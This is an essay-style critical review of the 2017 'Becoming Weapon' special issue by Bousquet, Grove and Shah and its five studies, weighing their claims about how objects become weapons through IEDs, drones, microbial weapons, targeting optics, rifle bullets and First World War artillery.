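# "Becoming Weapon": Antoine Bousquet, Jairus Grove and Nisha Shah on how things become weapons

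## The 2017 article and the views of weapons it opposes

"Becoming Weapon" is the title of a 2017 special issue of the journal *Critical Studies on Security* and of its eight-page introduction. The issue's editors work in International Relations, the branch of political science that studies war, diplomacy and other dealings between states. Scholars in that field have written a great deal about who buys weapons and how weapons affect the balance of power, but much less about how things become weapons. Bousquet, Grove and Shah (2017) argue that a weapon comes into being when people, objects, knowledge and surroundings combine in an arrangement that can wound and kill, and that nothing is a weapon by nature.

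Antoine Bousquet writes on the history of military science and technology, notably in *The Scientific Way of Warfare* and *The Eye of War*. E-International Relations' *Interview* (2024) introduces him as an associate professor and director of studies at the Swedish Defence University. Jairus Grove, a professor at the University of Hawai‘i at Mānoa, treats war as a kind of ecology, above all in *Savage Ecology* (2019). He also directs a centre for futures studies there, according to his faculty page (UH Mānoa, *Jairus Grove*). Nisha Shah is an associate professor at the University of Ottawa. CIPS, the university's policy research centre, describes her main project, *Calibrating Lethality*, as a history of the ethics of killing in war through the design of weapons.

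The introduction reviews earlier scholarship, makes its argument in a few dense pages and presents the issue's five studies, on desire, drones, microbes, sight and infantry rifles. It sets an agenda and reports no data, so its claims rest on its examples and on research that Bousquet, Grove and Shah published elsewhere. The accepted manuscript online is titled "Becoming War", while the journal printed the piece as "Becoming weapon: an opening call to arms". The central passage appears to be the same in both, judging by the published text quoted on the blog Geographical Imaginations. Bousquet, Grove and Shah later used the title *Becoming War* (2020) for a different article, which extends the approach from weapons to war.

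### Three bodies of work

Bousquet, Grove and Shah sort existing research on weapons into three streams. The first, the political economy of arms, covers who makes, sells and profits from weapons. Mary Kaldor's *The Baroque Arsenal* (1981) is among their examples, and they trace the idea that arms makers' economic interests affect how readily wars break out back to Machiavelli. The second, strategic studies, examines what weapons do for the states that hold them. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling treated the power to hurt as a means of bargaining, which a state can use without hurting anybody so long as the threat is credible. The third stream covers symbols and language. Carol Cohn's 1987 study of American nuclear planners, for instance, recorded how often they used sexual metaphors to talk about warheads.

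Bousquet, Grove and Shah think all this leaves the weapon itself largely unexamined. Kaldor can help explain why a factory makes tanks, Schelling what a missile threatens, and Cohn what the missile means to the people who plan with it, but each starts with a weapon that already exists. Bousquet, Grove and Shah say that newer work on the agency of weapons, meaning their capacity to make a difference to what happens, also starts once weapons are in circulation. They are still broadly sympathetic to this work. Society and Space's *How Flat Is Your Ontology?* places Grove among the "new materialists", who typically hold that studying discourse cannot by itself explain what material things do.

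The gap in International Relations seems real, and it is widest for ordinary weapons. The Wilson Quarterly's *Armed for a Fight*, a review of C. J. Chivers's history of light automatic weapons, makes much the same complaint that whole fields of study grew up around the nuclear bomb, while scholars more or less assumed that small arms had a static place on the battlefield. But Chivers had written the history of those small arms by 2017, so Bousquet, Grove and Shah found a lack of theory more than a lack of historical record.

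### The case for the instrumental view

"Becoming Weapon" mainly opposes what it calls a purely instrumental understanding of weapons, in which a weapon is a tool whose design and use follow from what people or states intend. Bousquet, Grove and Shah cite Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) for the version that dominates the study of national armaments, in which states acquire arms because doing so is in their rational interest. They spend little time on its merits, and dismiss nuclear deterrence theory in half a sentence as byzantine and hyper-rationalist.

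This view deserves a better hearing. A missile in its silo affects an adversary only through that adversary's beliefs about when its owner would launch. Without reference to reasons and beliefs, it is hard to explain why a government would pay for submarines that can survive a first strike and hit back. Reasons often explain procurement just as clearly, as when a state that faces a neighbour's tanks buys weapons that stop tanks. Even quantity has some predictive power. Grove concedes that when two armies fight in similar ways, the amount of force on each side gives "relatively predictable outcomes", and he uses the Gulf War of 1991 as his example.

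The introduction leaves room for some of this. Its closing paragraph describes war as the result of "rational calculations and moral injunctions", and it rejects the view that design and use flow straightforwardly from intention. Few good strategists hold that view. Schelling, for example, gave a chapter of *Arms and Influence* to the manipulation of risk, where states bargain with a danger that neither side fully controls. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the introduction's tone suggests. But the instrumental view does tend to take the available weapons as given and explain the choice among them. Bousquet, Grove and Shah pursue the separate question of how those weapons come to be available.

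### From object to arrangement

Bousquet, Grove and Shah begin by denying that any human artefact is intrinsically a weapon, including swords, explosives and chemical agents. Yet a passenger airplane, a shard of broken glass or a trained dog can serve as a weapon.

The sword is the hard case, since a smith made it for cutting people. Still, a sword in a museum cabinet cuts nobody, because it needs a trained user and an opponent within reach. The denial is therefore plausible as a claim about what an object can do by itself. But a sword, unlike an airliner, is made to kill, and "Becoming Weapon" does not dwell on that difference.

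Bousquet, Grove and Shah say that an arrangement of things becomes a weapon through a change of relations, "in intensity and context". An airliner on an ordinary flight, for example, has much the same mass, fuel and speed as it has when hijackers steer it into a building. Without altering any part of the machine, the hijackers make the energy of its flight lethal by changing who holds the controls and what lies in its path.

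"Becoming Weapon" then turns from the moment of killing to the network of relations that made the weapon possible and keeps it working. This network extends well past the factory and the arms market. Bousquet, Grove and Shah call it the "long tail" of weaponisation, the process by which something comes to serve as a weapon. The introduction gives no worked example, but Grove's book does. The US War Department wanted guns that soldiers could repair in the field, which required interchangeable parts. The inventor Thomas Blanchard, competing for government contracts, built lathes that could turn irregular shapes. At first only the Springfield Armory used them, and private factories got them later. Tracing the network behind an American army musket therefore leads to the history of mass production.

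A weapon's use, workings, meaning and effects on bodies can also change when its relations to its surroundings change. If that is right, a list of weapons is out of date as soon as someone makes it, and it is more useful to ask how something becomes a weapon under particular conditions.

"Becoming Weapon" relies mainly on two terms, assemblage and becoming. An assemblage is a working arrangement of people, objects, knowledge and surroundings whose effects come from how the parts are related. For example, a rifle, a drilled soldier, a supply of cartridges and an order to fire do together what none of them does alone. Becoming is continuous formation and change. The article takes the idea of the assemblage, and the habit of seeing stable things as temporary results of a process, from *A Thousand Plateaus* by the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. It takes the idea that a machine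 and its environment form each other, as cars and paved roads did, from Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology. Manuel DeLanda's *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991) had already applied similar ideas to military history.

Freeman (2021), in *Book club review*, an admiring notice of *Savage Ecology*, warns that the word "becoming" can tempt people to find a pattern in events as if they had thereby defined the conditions of those events. The warning also applies to the 2017 introduction. If everything is always becoming, saying that weapons become doesn't distinguish them from anything else, so the approach has to show its value by tracing how a particular weapon formed.

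### A rifle that stays the same and a bomb that does not

One of the introduction's two contrasting cases is the AK-47 assault rifle, or Kalashnikov, which has kept substantially the same design for sixty years and is used by states and insurgents all over the world. The authors explain its durability by analogy with ecology: some designs fit a niche in war so well that they stop changing. This explanation is thin as it stands, because they do not say what the niche is. An instrumentalist would say that fighters keep choosing the rifle because it works, and the introduction does not rule that out. The case does show that "perpetual formation" allows for long periods in which the hardware hardly changes, while the people who carry it and what it stands for change a good deal.

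The AK-47 may well be the most influential weapon of its time, as "Becoming Weapon" says, but the paper probably gives it about double its true share of the world's firearms. Citing Bousquet's *A Revolution in Military Affairs?* (2017), it puts that share at a fifth of an estimated 500 million firearms in circulation, or 100 million rifles. That count matches the top of an earlier estimate by the Small Arms Survey (2007), a research project on firearms, which counted 50 to 100 million Kalashnikovs among 875 million firearms, or about 6 to 11 per cent. By 2017, according to the Survey's *Global Firearms Holdings*, the world total had passed one billion. Another of its notes reports that analysts who went through manufacturers' records concluded that nobody can reliably estimate the number of these rifles.

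At the other extreme is the improvised explosive device, or IED, the home-made bomb of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Grove had examined it the year before in *An Insurgency of Things* (2016), an article he revised as a chapter of his book. In the book he draws on some 7,500 incident reports from Afghanistan, which US forces filed between 2004 and 2009 and the soldier Chelsea Manning leaked. The army tried to sort the bombs by whether they were carried in a vehicle or on a person's body, or set off by wire, by radio or by the victim stepping on them. In 44 per cent of cases, the blast left too little behind to classify the bomb.

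IED attacks in Afghanistan rose from 797 in 2006 to 15,222 in 2012, while the Pentagon's organisation for defeating IEDs spent $23.26 billion. Each device cost between $30 and $267. Grove calculates that the United States spent $1,613 for every dollar the insurgents spent. This figure is somewhat too high, because he compares the organisation's whole budget with the cost of the Afghan bombs alone, and the organisation also worked in Iraq.

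Grove is most interested in how the bomb changed. When paved roads made it harder to bury explosives, insurgents turned to charges that were triggered by a passing vehicle's heat and could fire a slug of molten copper from as far as a hundred yards away. Soldiers hung toasters and hair dryers on ten-foot booms ahead of their vehicles to trigger the charges early. Within weeks insurgents had angled the charges to strike behind the decoy, and the soldiers responded with adjustable heat decoys. Jammers blocked radio triggers, but in 2010 bombs appeared that were set off by the jammers themselves. Insurgents in Afghanistan also built a wooden pressure switch with no metal for a detector to find.

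Grove goes too far when he says that the $3 billion which went into developing jammers was "spent in vain". The countermeasures saved lives, though they were ruinously expensive and the bombs kept changing. In Iraq, according to the defence website War on the Rocks, better armour and jammers raised the number of attacks it took to cause one casualty from five to twenty. Grove's own table shows a similar pattern in Afghanistan, with 15,225 attacks and 368 American deaths in 2010, and almost exactly as many attacks but 132 deaths in 2012. Troop numbers fell by about 30 per cent over those two years, which accounts for part of the drop in deaths but not most of it.

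A more awkward point for "Becoming Weapon" is that people made every move in this contest on purpose. An insurgent tilted a charge to hit the crew behind the decoy. The instrumental view explains this very well, and a strategist would call it ordinary adaptation between two thinking opponents.

It explains the parts and the target less well. No planner had stockpiled the forgotten land mines, old artillery shells, dead phones and garage door openers, which were left over from earlier wars and from a worldwide trade in electronic waste. The American army depended on truck convoys, which needed large roads. Grove remarks that IEDs would not have stopped the Ostrogoths of the sixth century. The closest ancient parallel he finds is Caesar's siege of Alesia in 52 BCE, where Roman soldiers hid spikes in pits scattered across the field, so that the Gauls could no longer trust their own ground. A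 roadside bomb is formidable against an army that depends on roads but nearly useless against one that does not, and nobody could learn this by taking the bomb apart. This is the best evidence in the introduction and Grove's study that a weapon's power lies in its relations.

### If anything can become a weapon

Bousquet, Grove and Shah deliberately leave "weapon" undefined, although the word may then seem too broad to distinguish weapons from anything else. It can cover airliners, broken glass and a dead goat stuffed with artillery shells, which is on Grove's list of IEDs. They avoid a definition because it sorts objects into what they call the "weapons box", usually on the strength of common sense, and nobody then asks how the objects got there.

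Grove answers the worry with a story by Matt Gallagher, an American officer in Iraq. On patrol one night, Gallagher saw a plastic rectangle under an overturned crate, with a spool of shiny wire leading out of it. He was about to radio for the bomb specialists when he realised it was a Bon Jovi cassette with its tape unwound. A crate, plastic and something like wire could have made a bomb, but here they did not. Anything can become a weapon, but not everything is one, and Gallagher's life depended on telling the difference. Grove also borrows the example of coral reefs, which have no fixed list of parts and can grow on concrete or a sunken ship, yet nobody confuses a reef with a parking lot. He is alert to the danger of a theory in which everything is connected and nothing is distinct, which he calls "cosmic pulp", a phrase from Guattari. He thinks concepts have to distinguish between things,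 even if they do not last for ever.

This answers the crude form of the objection but leaves open what makes some arrangements weapons. Tranchemontagne, writing in a US military journal, defines the IED as a weapon that someone makes or places in an unconventional way, with destructive or noxious chemicals, designed to kill, harass, deny movement and so on. At a minimum it has an explosive charge and a means of setting it off. The goat and the wooden box both fit this definition. The endless variety of parts rules out defining IEDs by their parts, but not by their purpose.

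Bousquet, Grove and Shah rely on a criterion too. They say that an arrangement becomes a weapon when it comes to cause death and dismemberment. By itself, that would count a motorway pile-up as a weapon and exclude a missile that sits in its silo for forty years. Elsewhere they speak of things entering assemblages of "violent intentionality", which deals with both cases but brings back the intention that they meant to demote. They could reply that the arrangement itself helps to form the intention, and one of the five studies argues along those lines. Even so, they would need the intention, wherever it comes from, to tell a weapon from an accident. Victims may also make this distinction by intention. Grove cites a study of British veterans by Norman Jones and others, which found slightly more intense post-traumatic stress from bombs that a person sets off by wire than from other types. The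 researchers attributed the difference to the knowledge that somebody had meant to kill.

Doing without a definition of weapons also causes practical problems. Grove criticises both the campaigners for the treaty against land mines and the American officials who opposed it, because both treated the mine as a discrete object. The campaigners hoped to ban mines and clear them away, while the officials hoped to keep them for their own defence. Old mines then turned up inside IEDs and killed American soldiers. But if abandoned mines are raw material for later bombs, a ban on making mines reduces the supply, and a ban has to name the things that states may not make. Lawyers who review a new weapon before a state fields it also need to know what counts as a weapon. Refusing to define weapons is sensible as a rule for research, because a scholar who fixes the list in advance will miss things like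 fertiliser and phones. But the claim that nobody can say what a weapon is is unconvincing, since the article's own phrase about violent intentionality is already a partial definition.

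## Five studies and their disagreement over human control

If an arrangement needs some violent intention before it counts as a weapon, we need to explain where that intention comes from. Four of the special issue's five studies bear on that question, and they disagree about whether people control their weapons or weapons shape the people who use them. Meiches, a political theorist at the University of Washington's Tacoma campus, argues that weapons act on human desire. Kindervater's *The technological rationality of the drone strike* (2017) presents automated killing as fulfilling a human ambition. Gitte du Plessis writes about microbes that escape the control of the states trying to use them. Bousquet's *Lethal visions* (2017) traces how eye and weapon merged. The fifth study, Nisha Shah's history of the infantry rifle, asks how one way of killing became acceptable.

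### Automation as a human ambition

Katharine Hall Kindervater, who also publishes as Katharine Hall, calls the drone strike "perhaps the realization of a dream of an early modern scientific project" in the passage that Bousquet and colleagues quote. She thinks it is backwards to describe the armed drone, as many people do, as a machine that is taking war out of human hands.

She argues, roughly, that early modern science set out to know nature in order to master it. Human senses and judgement are unreliable, so anyone who wants complete mastery will try to remove human error wherever it occurs, including in war. In her view, removing the fallible person from killing therefore carries out a human wish for command.

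Kindervater supports the recent part of this story with archival research. Geographical Imaginations' *Drone observations* reproduces a summary of her doctoral work, which covers British drones in the early years of the two world wars, American development in the Cold War, and the 1990s. She found that armies increasingly relied on surveillance and picked out targets faster and more individually. The armed Predator combined these trends, because the aircraft that watched a person could now also kill them. She calls the result "lethal surveillance".

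She turns to philosophy for the older part. Hall (2019), in *Linear Perspective, the Modern Subject, and the Martial Gaze*, begins with Leon Battista Alberti, the Renaissance writer who set out a method for drawing what the eye sees in correct proportion. Alberti thought so highly of the eye that he put a winged one on his bronze self-portrait. Two centuries later, Descartes worried that he might be dreaming, but reasoned that two and three make five whether he was awake or asleep, so he trusted geometry over his senses. Kindervater thinks this way of knowing, which still centres on sight but relies on mathematics to make it trustworthy, fits easily into military automation.

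Kindervater's argument is weakest where it links Descartes to the Predator. An air force may want a pilotless aircraft because it doesn't want its pilots shot down, and we can explain that motive without a theory of modern science. The two trends in the archives could reflect a dream of mastery, but they could also reflect a series of officers solving immediate problems. To show that the dream influenced the development of drones, Kindervater would need cases where planners tried to remove human error even when doing so cost more money or reduced safety or effectiveness.

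Drones also don't work especially well as instruments of mastery. In *Forensic Aesthetics for Militarized Drone Strikes*, İşcen (2019) points out that they regularly crash or hit civilians, and that they depend on noisy, delayed signals. This is evidence against the view that people have achieved mastery, but it counts less against Kindervater, who writes about the ambition to achieve it. In her 2019 essay she sides with Spinoza, who mocked the belief that everything in nature exists for human use, and she extends his criticism to the belief that people can simply direct technology to the ends they want. She also warns that scholars who dwell on machines displacing people may overlook how actively people are building this world, and so how they might build a different one.

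### Where control gives out

The best documented case against mastery is du Plessis's *Microbial Geopolitics* (2017), a dissertation at the University of Hawai‘i with Grove on its committee. She asks why states have used biological weapons so little when the germs are so deadly. Inhaled anthrax kills up to 90 per cent of untreated victims, and the Soviet Union made hundreds of tons of it for war but never used it. She finds only two incidents in which weaponised anthrax killed people. Spores leaked from a Soviet laboratory at Sverdlovsk in 1979 (she gives the year as 1976) and killed at least 68. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and newsrooms, killing five, and investigators concluded that the sender was a US army biodefence scientist. In both cases a state's own employees had produced the germs that killed its citizens.

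The rest of her history follows much the same pattern. She draws it from published studies and the memoir of the Soviet programme manager Ken Alibek. Japan released plague-infected fleas in China during the Second World War, but also infected its own troops and gained no advantage. In 1950 the US army sprayed supposedly harmless bacteria into the fog over San Francisco; ten people fell ill and one died. Alibek caught tularemia in 1983 after walking into a spill at his laboratory. He was wearing a protective suit, but brushed his face as he took it off.

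Other scholars explain the rarity of attacks by technical difficulty, deterrence or disarmament treaties. Du Plessis finds these explanations insufficient, noting that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban and carried on its weapons programme. She instead uses Deleuze and Guattari's concept of the "war machine", a force that arises outside the state and that the state tries to capture for its armies. A government can train a horse or a dolphin and still use its speed or its senses, but it cannot train microbes, which spread by contagion and mutation. No state can direct them while they spread freely, and they no longer threaten an enemy once they are confined to a laboratory. She concludes that nobody can control microbes well enough to make a systematic weapon of them, or to build a perfect defence.

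This dilemma is too neat, because her own account of the European conquest of the Americas includes a way out. Disease killed enormous numbers of indigenous people but largely spared the Europeans, who had acquired immunity. Nobody planned that, but a state could try to get the same effect on purpose by vaccinating its soldiers before an attack. Anthrax is also an awkward main example for a theory of contagion, since it very rarely spreads between people.

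Some of Du Plessis's disagreement with the technical explanation is also only about words. Specialists say that germs are hard to keep alive through storage and delivery because heat, humidity and sunlight affect them. These are facts about microbes, though Du Plessis complains that such accounts ignore microbes. She writes of their "indifferent refusal" to serve the state, but a bacterium that dies in sunlight hasn't refused anything. Her history shows that states have controlled these weapons badly and have mostly harmed the wrong people, but not that they can never do better. Her forecast that advances in biotechnology won't alter the pattern is therefore the least well-supported part of her argument.

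She also limits the claim to living things. Chemicals behave differently, and her later work on them emphasizes politics. Du Plessis (2025) observes in *Poison* that pesticides and chemical weapons share active ingredients that attack the nerves of both insects and people, although governments treat pesticides as a farming staple and chemical weapons as an exceptional evil.

### How the eye joined the weapon

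Bousquet looks for the loss of human control in cases where weapons work well. His article describes four operations by which armies connected seeing with killing, and the bodily discipline each one imposed.

Aiming aligns the line of sight with the line of fire. Rifle sights are a simple device for doing this. The shooter lines up a notch near the eye, a post near the muzzle and the target. The shooter also has to hold still and control his breathing, so the weapon already requires a certain posture.

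Ranging measures the distance to the target, which a gunner needs because shells fall as they fly. Before radar, warships used optical rangefinders, long tubes with a lens at each end. The operator brought the two images of the target together, and the angle between the two lines of sight gave the distance. For small angles, the distance is the length of the tube divided by the angle in radians. With lenses three yards apart and a ship 10,000 yards away, the angle is 0.0003 radians, or about a sixtieth of a degree. An error of one per cent in that angle, which is too small for the unaided eye to detect, would put the shell about 100 yards off.

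Tracking means following a moving target and predicting where it will be. Before radar, armies listened for aircraft with pairs of giant horns, one for each ear, which the listener turned until the sound was equally loud on both sides. Sound takes about fourteen seconds to travel three miles, and in that time an aircraft flying at 100 miles an hour moves about 700 yards. Gunners who aimed at the source of the sound would miss, so somebody had to calculate the aircraft's future position, using the direction the listener had found.

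Guiding steers the weapon to the target after launch. During the Second World War the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to peck at an image of the target inside a bomb's nose, so that the pecks would correct its course. The bomb was never used in combat. In the Vietnam War the American Walleye bomb used a television camera instead. *When Looks Can Kill*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, recalls that by the 1991 Gulf War American television viewers were watching through cameras on the missiles.

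In each of these operations a living body becomes one part of a larger mechanism, and later devices can often do without the body. Bousquet's book *The Eye of War* (2018) traces this process back to the invention of linear perspective, and so to the Renaissance, where Kindervater's account also begins. In an essay of the same title that introduced the book to an online symposium, Bousquet (2019) explains why he reaches a different conclusion. Perspective promised the viewer a new mastery of the world by turning sight into a rational procedure, but a machine can carry out that procedure. The book's last image, as Kindervater describes it, is of an instructor recording the movements of a bomber overhead from inside a dark tent that works as a camera obscura. He helps to perfect the targeting process and is also subject to it.

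Bousquet's article ends with the laser. With an ordinary weapon, there is a delay between finding a target and hitting it, and according to The Brooklyn Rail (2017), the complications of war lie in that delay. A laser weapon attacks with light, the medium of sight, so seeing and destroying a target would happen at almost the same time. Bousquet notes the irony that laser weapons were first used to blind people. He concludes that perception is "becoming-weapon" and that the eye no longer simply controls the weapon.

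The laser works better as a symbol than as an example, because a beam strong enough to bring down a drone usually has to stay on one spot for several seconds, and somebody or something must first decide that the object is a target. More generally, Bousquet shows convincingly that people have handed over skills, but not that they have lost authority. A rangefinder, for instance, takes over a task that the gunner did badly and gives him a number he can use, which looks like a gain in control. To show a loss of authority, Bousquet needs cases in which the equipment changes what people decide to do.

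In *A Martial Gaze Conscious of Itself*, from the same symposium, Grove is most interested in the book's prototypes and failed gadgets, including the pigeon bomb and a set of First World War targeting helmets. The helmets looked absurd, but he sees them as an early form of the displays that now project data in front of a pilot's eyes. He compares them to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Hardly anybody built one as Bentham drew it, but the design shaped schools, factories and a student dormitory in Texas where Grove once lived. In the same way, an idea for a machine can shape later machines even if it never works itself.

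Grove agrees with Bousquet that nobody is in command of the process. He stresses that the book describes military claims to frictionless power as delusional, and that armies have spread the capacity for violence across the world without creating much more order. He criticises Bousquet for not being "darkly creative enough". Bousquet treats the individual person as the smallest thing a military will target, whereas Grove expects militaries to go further and target body parts, behaviour and ideas.

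That is speculation, and Grove presents it as such. His defence of prototypes is more useful, because it explains why a history of targeting should include a bomb that never flew in combat. But it also makes the history harder to test, since devices that worked and devices that failed can both count as steps in the same development. A fair test would also look for promising prototypes that had no successors.

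### Can a weapon want anything?

Meiches goes further than Bousquet. He makes a theoretical argument, using recent materialist philosophy to reinterpret debates over war, insecurity and technological development. He says weapons are "pluripotential", meaning they can act in ways nobody intended. Above all, he describes them as "entities that operate on desire". In his account, they prompt people to look after them, seek them out and treat them as essential to political life, and they "exploit fear, conflict, and profit" to create the conditions for more weapons to appear.

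One objection is that a gun has no wants or intentions. It can influence a person, as a steep hill can influence a walker, but verbs such as "exploit" describe that influence as if it were a plan. This confusion may also do harm if it lets the people who design, sell and fire weapons shift some of the blame onto their equipment.

Leese and Hoijtink (2019), in *How (not) to talk about technology*, give the standard reply. They call technologies political agents because technologies affect political action, and they explicitly exclude consciousness and free will from this definition. Agency in this sense arises from interaction and doesn't exist in a person or thing beforehand. Their example, borrowed from the political theorist Jane Bennett, is the North American blackout of 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people. Generators dropped out in Ohio and Michigan, a brush fire damaged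 one line, other lines touched trees, and the overload spread from plant to plant. Nobody intended the result, and a description of only the human decisions would leave out most of how it happened.

This answers the charge of confusion but leaves a weak claim, since almost everything makes a difference to something. Leese and Hoijtink admit that their claim may seem banal. The blackout also shows how easily a focus on things can obscure what people did or failed to do. The official investigation found that an Ohio utility had failed to trim the trees under its lines. The trees made a difference, but only the utility could have been expected to trim them.

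Meiches's argument needs more than this modest sense of agency. In this sense weapons can "prompt" conduct, because their presence can change what somebody wants without any intention on their part, but they can't "exploit" unless the word is shorthand for selection. Suppose a state buys missiles, its frightened neighbour buys some too, and the first state then finds it needs more. Missiles that frighten neighbours will multiply faster than weapons that reassure them, though no missile has a goal. This is probably the best version of Meiches's argument, but the older literature already explains such arms races by fear, calculation and the profits of arms makers. Desire would add something only where people still want a weapon after the threat and the profits have gone.

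Leese and Hoijtink also distinguish two kinds of determinism, the belief that technology enters politics as a fixed cause from outside. The instrumental kind extends to all technology roughly the view of weapons that "Becoming Weapon" opposes. The essentialist kind treats technology as a force with a direction of its own. They want close study of how people and machines work together, rather than a picture in which either is master and the other slave. By this standard, Meiches comes close to making machines the masters by treating weapons as the exploiters. Kindervater has a similar problem when she finds a violent rationality in modern technology itself. Bousquet is less open to this criticism because he describes particular mechanisms, though his history from aiming to the laser can make the outcome seem inevitable. Grove defends him by emphasising how often that history stalls and changes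 course.

### Whose control?

Kindervater and Bousquet agree on more than the introduction to the special issue suggests. In *Returning the Gaze*, his reply to the symposium, Bousquet welcomes her account of Descartes as a useful supplement to his own. He says the drive for mastery is a familiar theme, and so is its ironic result, in which people fall under the power of what they have made. He claims originality only for stressing how large a part war plays in that reversal.

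They still disagree about how to describe the outcome. Kindervater sees automation as completing the attempt at human mastery, even if mastery was always partly an illusion, while Bousquet and Meiches see it as undermining the idea of a sovereign user who first decides and then picks up a tool. A drone strike that kills the wrong person can't settle this, because one side will see a flawed attempt at command and the other a crew misled by its screens.

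Comparisons would provide better evidence. Kindervater's view would gain support if design records showed that planners removed people to have their own orders carried out more exactly, and if the machines changed when the planners' aims changed. The opposite view would gain support if aims changed after a system arrived and the new aims were easier to predict from the system than from the threat, or if crews with the same orders, looking at the same scene, made different decisions depending on their display. Long observation of crews at work would also help. For *24/7*, Elish (2018) spent fourteen months between 2010 and 2015 among people who deployed, planned or assessed US Air Force drone operations.

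Such research might find that both sides are right about different people. Kindervater's human being is the scientific subject of modern philosophy, who knows the world and commands it, while Bousquet's is often a soldier looking through an instrument. A system that lets a general see and strike anywhere may give the general more control but leave its operator very little to decide. A person under a drone is in a third position, and it may matter little to them whether the operator or the general has lost control. Kindervater criticises *The Eye of War* for leaving out racial violence, and suggests that the fate of "the human subject" might look very different from that position.

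## Can weapons and war be studied without first condemning them?

Readers who think first of the people a drone threatens may wonder why anyone should study its history without condemning it. In their 2017 introduction, Bousquet and colleagues complain that research on weapons is stuck between "techno-fetishism" and "normative-polemical rejections". Enthusiasts describe how well a weapon destroys things, opponents say it is wrong, and both take its existence for granted.

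In *Becoming War* (2020), Bousquet and colleagues direct the complaint at critical scholars, whom they accuse of "normative queasiness". They think many studies set out to show that war is evil, show it, and stop there, though they don't object to moral positions as such. They give little evidence that studies do this. They count 78 articles in the journal *Critical Military Studies* between 2015 and mid-2019 that use the word "militarization", but using the word doesn't show that a scholar has stopped investigating.

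### How a rifle should kill

Nisha Shah's *Gunning for War*, the rifle study in the 2017 special issue, is the best example of what they want instead. Shah attributes most deaths in war to infantry rifles and asks how they became such ordinary equipment. She draws on test reports, bullet specifications and field surgeons' records of what bullets did to flesh and bone. Her material comes mainly from the late nineteenth century, when the rifle changed quickly and engineers were deciding what the next bullets should do.

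Shah calls the outcome the calibration of lethality, by which she means that design, testing and norms together settle how a weapon should kill, and so make that killing acceptable. A military bullet has to fly straight and put a soldier out of action, but it also has to avoid causing injuries that the law regards as unnecessary. In her view, these requirements help define the weapon from the start, so engineers do not make a neutral tool that moralists judge afterwards.

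Rifles were more accurate than smooth-bored muskets but slower to load, because the bullet had to fit tightly enough to grip the grooves in the barrel. In the 1840s the French officer Claude-Étienne Minié perfected a conical bullet that dropped in easily and expanded to fit the grooves when the gun fired. The British army was the first to adopt a rifle that fired this kind of bullet for general service, and its Enfield reached the Crimean War in 1855, according to Shah (2019), in *Ethical dispositions designing the injuries of war*. The wounds were terrible, and Abbenhuis (2026), in *When is a bullet too deadly to use?*, a summary of her history of the dum-dum bullet, reports that commentators called the new bullets "angels of death".

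In 1868 the St Petersburg Declaration banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams on the grounds, stated in its preamble, that an army needs only to disable enemy soldiers, so a weapon that uselessly aggravates their suffering goes too far. By the 1890s, bullets fired with smokeless powder seemed to leave cleaner wounds that surgeons could treat more easily, and some people hailed them as "humanitarian". Inventors soon altered them to wound as badly as the old ones. The British version, named after the arsenal at Dum Dum in Bengal, expanded inside the body. Britain used it in India and Sudan, and in 1899 the Hague Peace Conference outlawed such bullets.

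Shah found that the conference had partly focused on the wrong bullet. British forces already thought the dum-dum shot less well than an earlier model, the Mark II, and had moved on to the hollow-pointed Mark IV, which had a similar effect on the body. A confidential letter to Sir John Ardagh, a British delegate, put production of the Mark IV at a million a week. People who knew the ammunition worried that a ban on the dum-dum would also cover the Mark IV.

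This is good evidence that accuracy, wounding, law and factory output had all become part of one design problem. It is weaker evidence that calibration made the killing acceptable, because the British wanted the wound and the law was an obstacle to it.

Shah's argument works better for what happened next. When governments and the Red Cross returned to the subject in the 1970s, they discussed almost only the small, fast 5.56 mm round used in newer automatic rifles. Shah points out that arguing about ammunition doesn't make the rifle itself objectionable, and only amounts to asking armies to use it more responsibly. One participant in a 1974 meeting of experts insisted that banning "unnecessary" suffering was not meant to condone the rest. Tolerating something does differ from approving of it, but a rule against the worst bullets can still make the ordinary ones seem acceptable, whatever its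 drafters intended.

Matthew Ford, who has studied the science of ammunition, supports Shah's account of how norms and knowledge become part of a weapon. He argues that scientists who tried to define the point at which ammunition kills left serious uncertainties unresolved, and that armies' beliefs about their own power now rest on them. If he is right, the word "calibration" implies more precision than the scientists achieved.

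Abbenhuis adds that expanding bullets became common after 1899. Hunters and police forces used them, and most pistols fired them. "Dum-dum" became mainly an accusation that belligerents made against each other through two world wars. So the ban did not settle one acceptable way for a bullet to kill, since people tolerated the same sort of wound in some settings and denounced it in others.

The dispute over expanding bullets also depended on who would be shot. Ardagh defended the bullets at The Hague by arguing that a "civilised" soldier stops when he is hit, while a "barbarian" keeps charging. The journalist W. T. Stead warned him that news of expanding bullets going to Africa, for a possible war against the Boers, had angered people in the Netherlands, who thought of the Boers as kin. The declaration bound its signatories only in wars against one another, so it did not cover most colonial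 campaigns.

### Economy and empire

Artillery caused more casualties than rifles in the First World War, and most of its victims were killed or maimed without anyone aiming at them individually. In *Devastation*, Pomarède (2025) thinks work on calibration, including Shah's and Ford's, has trouble explaining killing on this scale. This work explains how engineers and lawyers came to accept a certain kind of wound, but tends to treat mass destruction as a general consequence of modern technology. He thinks armies produced it deliberately, by trying to be efficient.

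His evidence comes from American and French military archives, in records of field artillery from 1914 to the Indochina wars. He was struck by how gunners wrote about appalling violence in the language of good housekeeping. They were applying the economy of force, the principle that an army should get the greatest effect from the least expenditure. Even under this principle, French production rose from 3,396,000 shells in 1914 to 70,588,000 in 1917, according to figures that Pomarède takes from an earlier history. That is about twenty-one times as many, although the comparison somewhat exaggerates the growth because France was at peace until August 1914.

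A French artillery instruction of 1916 advised gunners to save their shells for the moment when they would kill the most people. Shelling the enemy's trenches ahead of an expected attack could waste shells, since the enemy might stay under cover for hours. Gunners were to wait until the attackers climbed out and then fire as intensely as possible, preferably with shrapnel, which burst in the air and sprayed metal over men in the open.

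Pomarède makes a convincing case that this way of thinking turned mass killing into routine administration. He also says that it abolished the distinction between means and ends, so that armies destroyed for the sake of destroying. The 1916 instruction doesn't show that, because its gunners were obviously trying to stop an assault. The deadlock in the trenches would also have pushed any industrial state to make more shells, whatever its officers believed about efficiency. Better evidence would be batteries that kept firing because their figures looked good, even after there was no military reason to fire.

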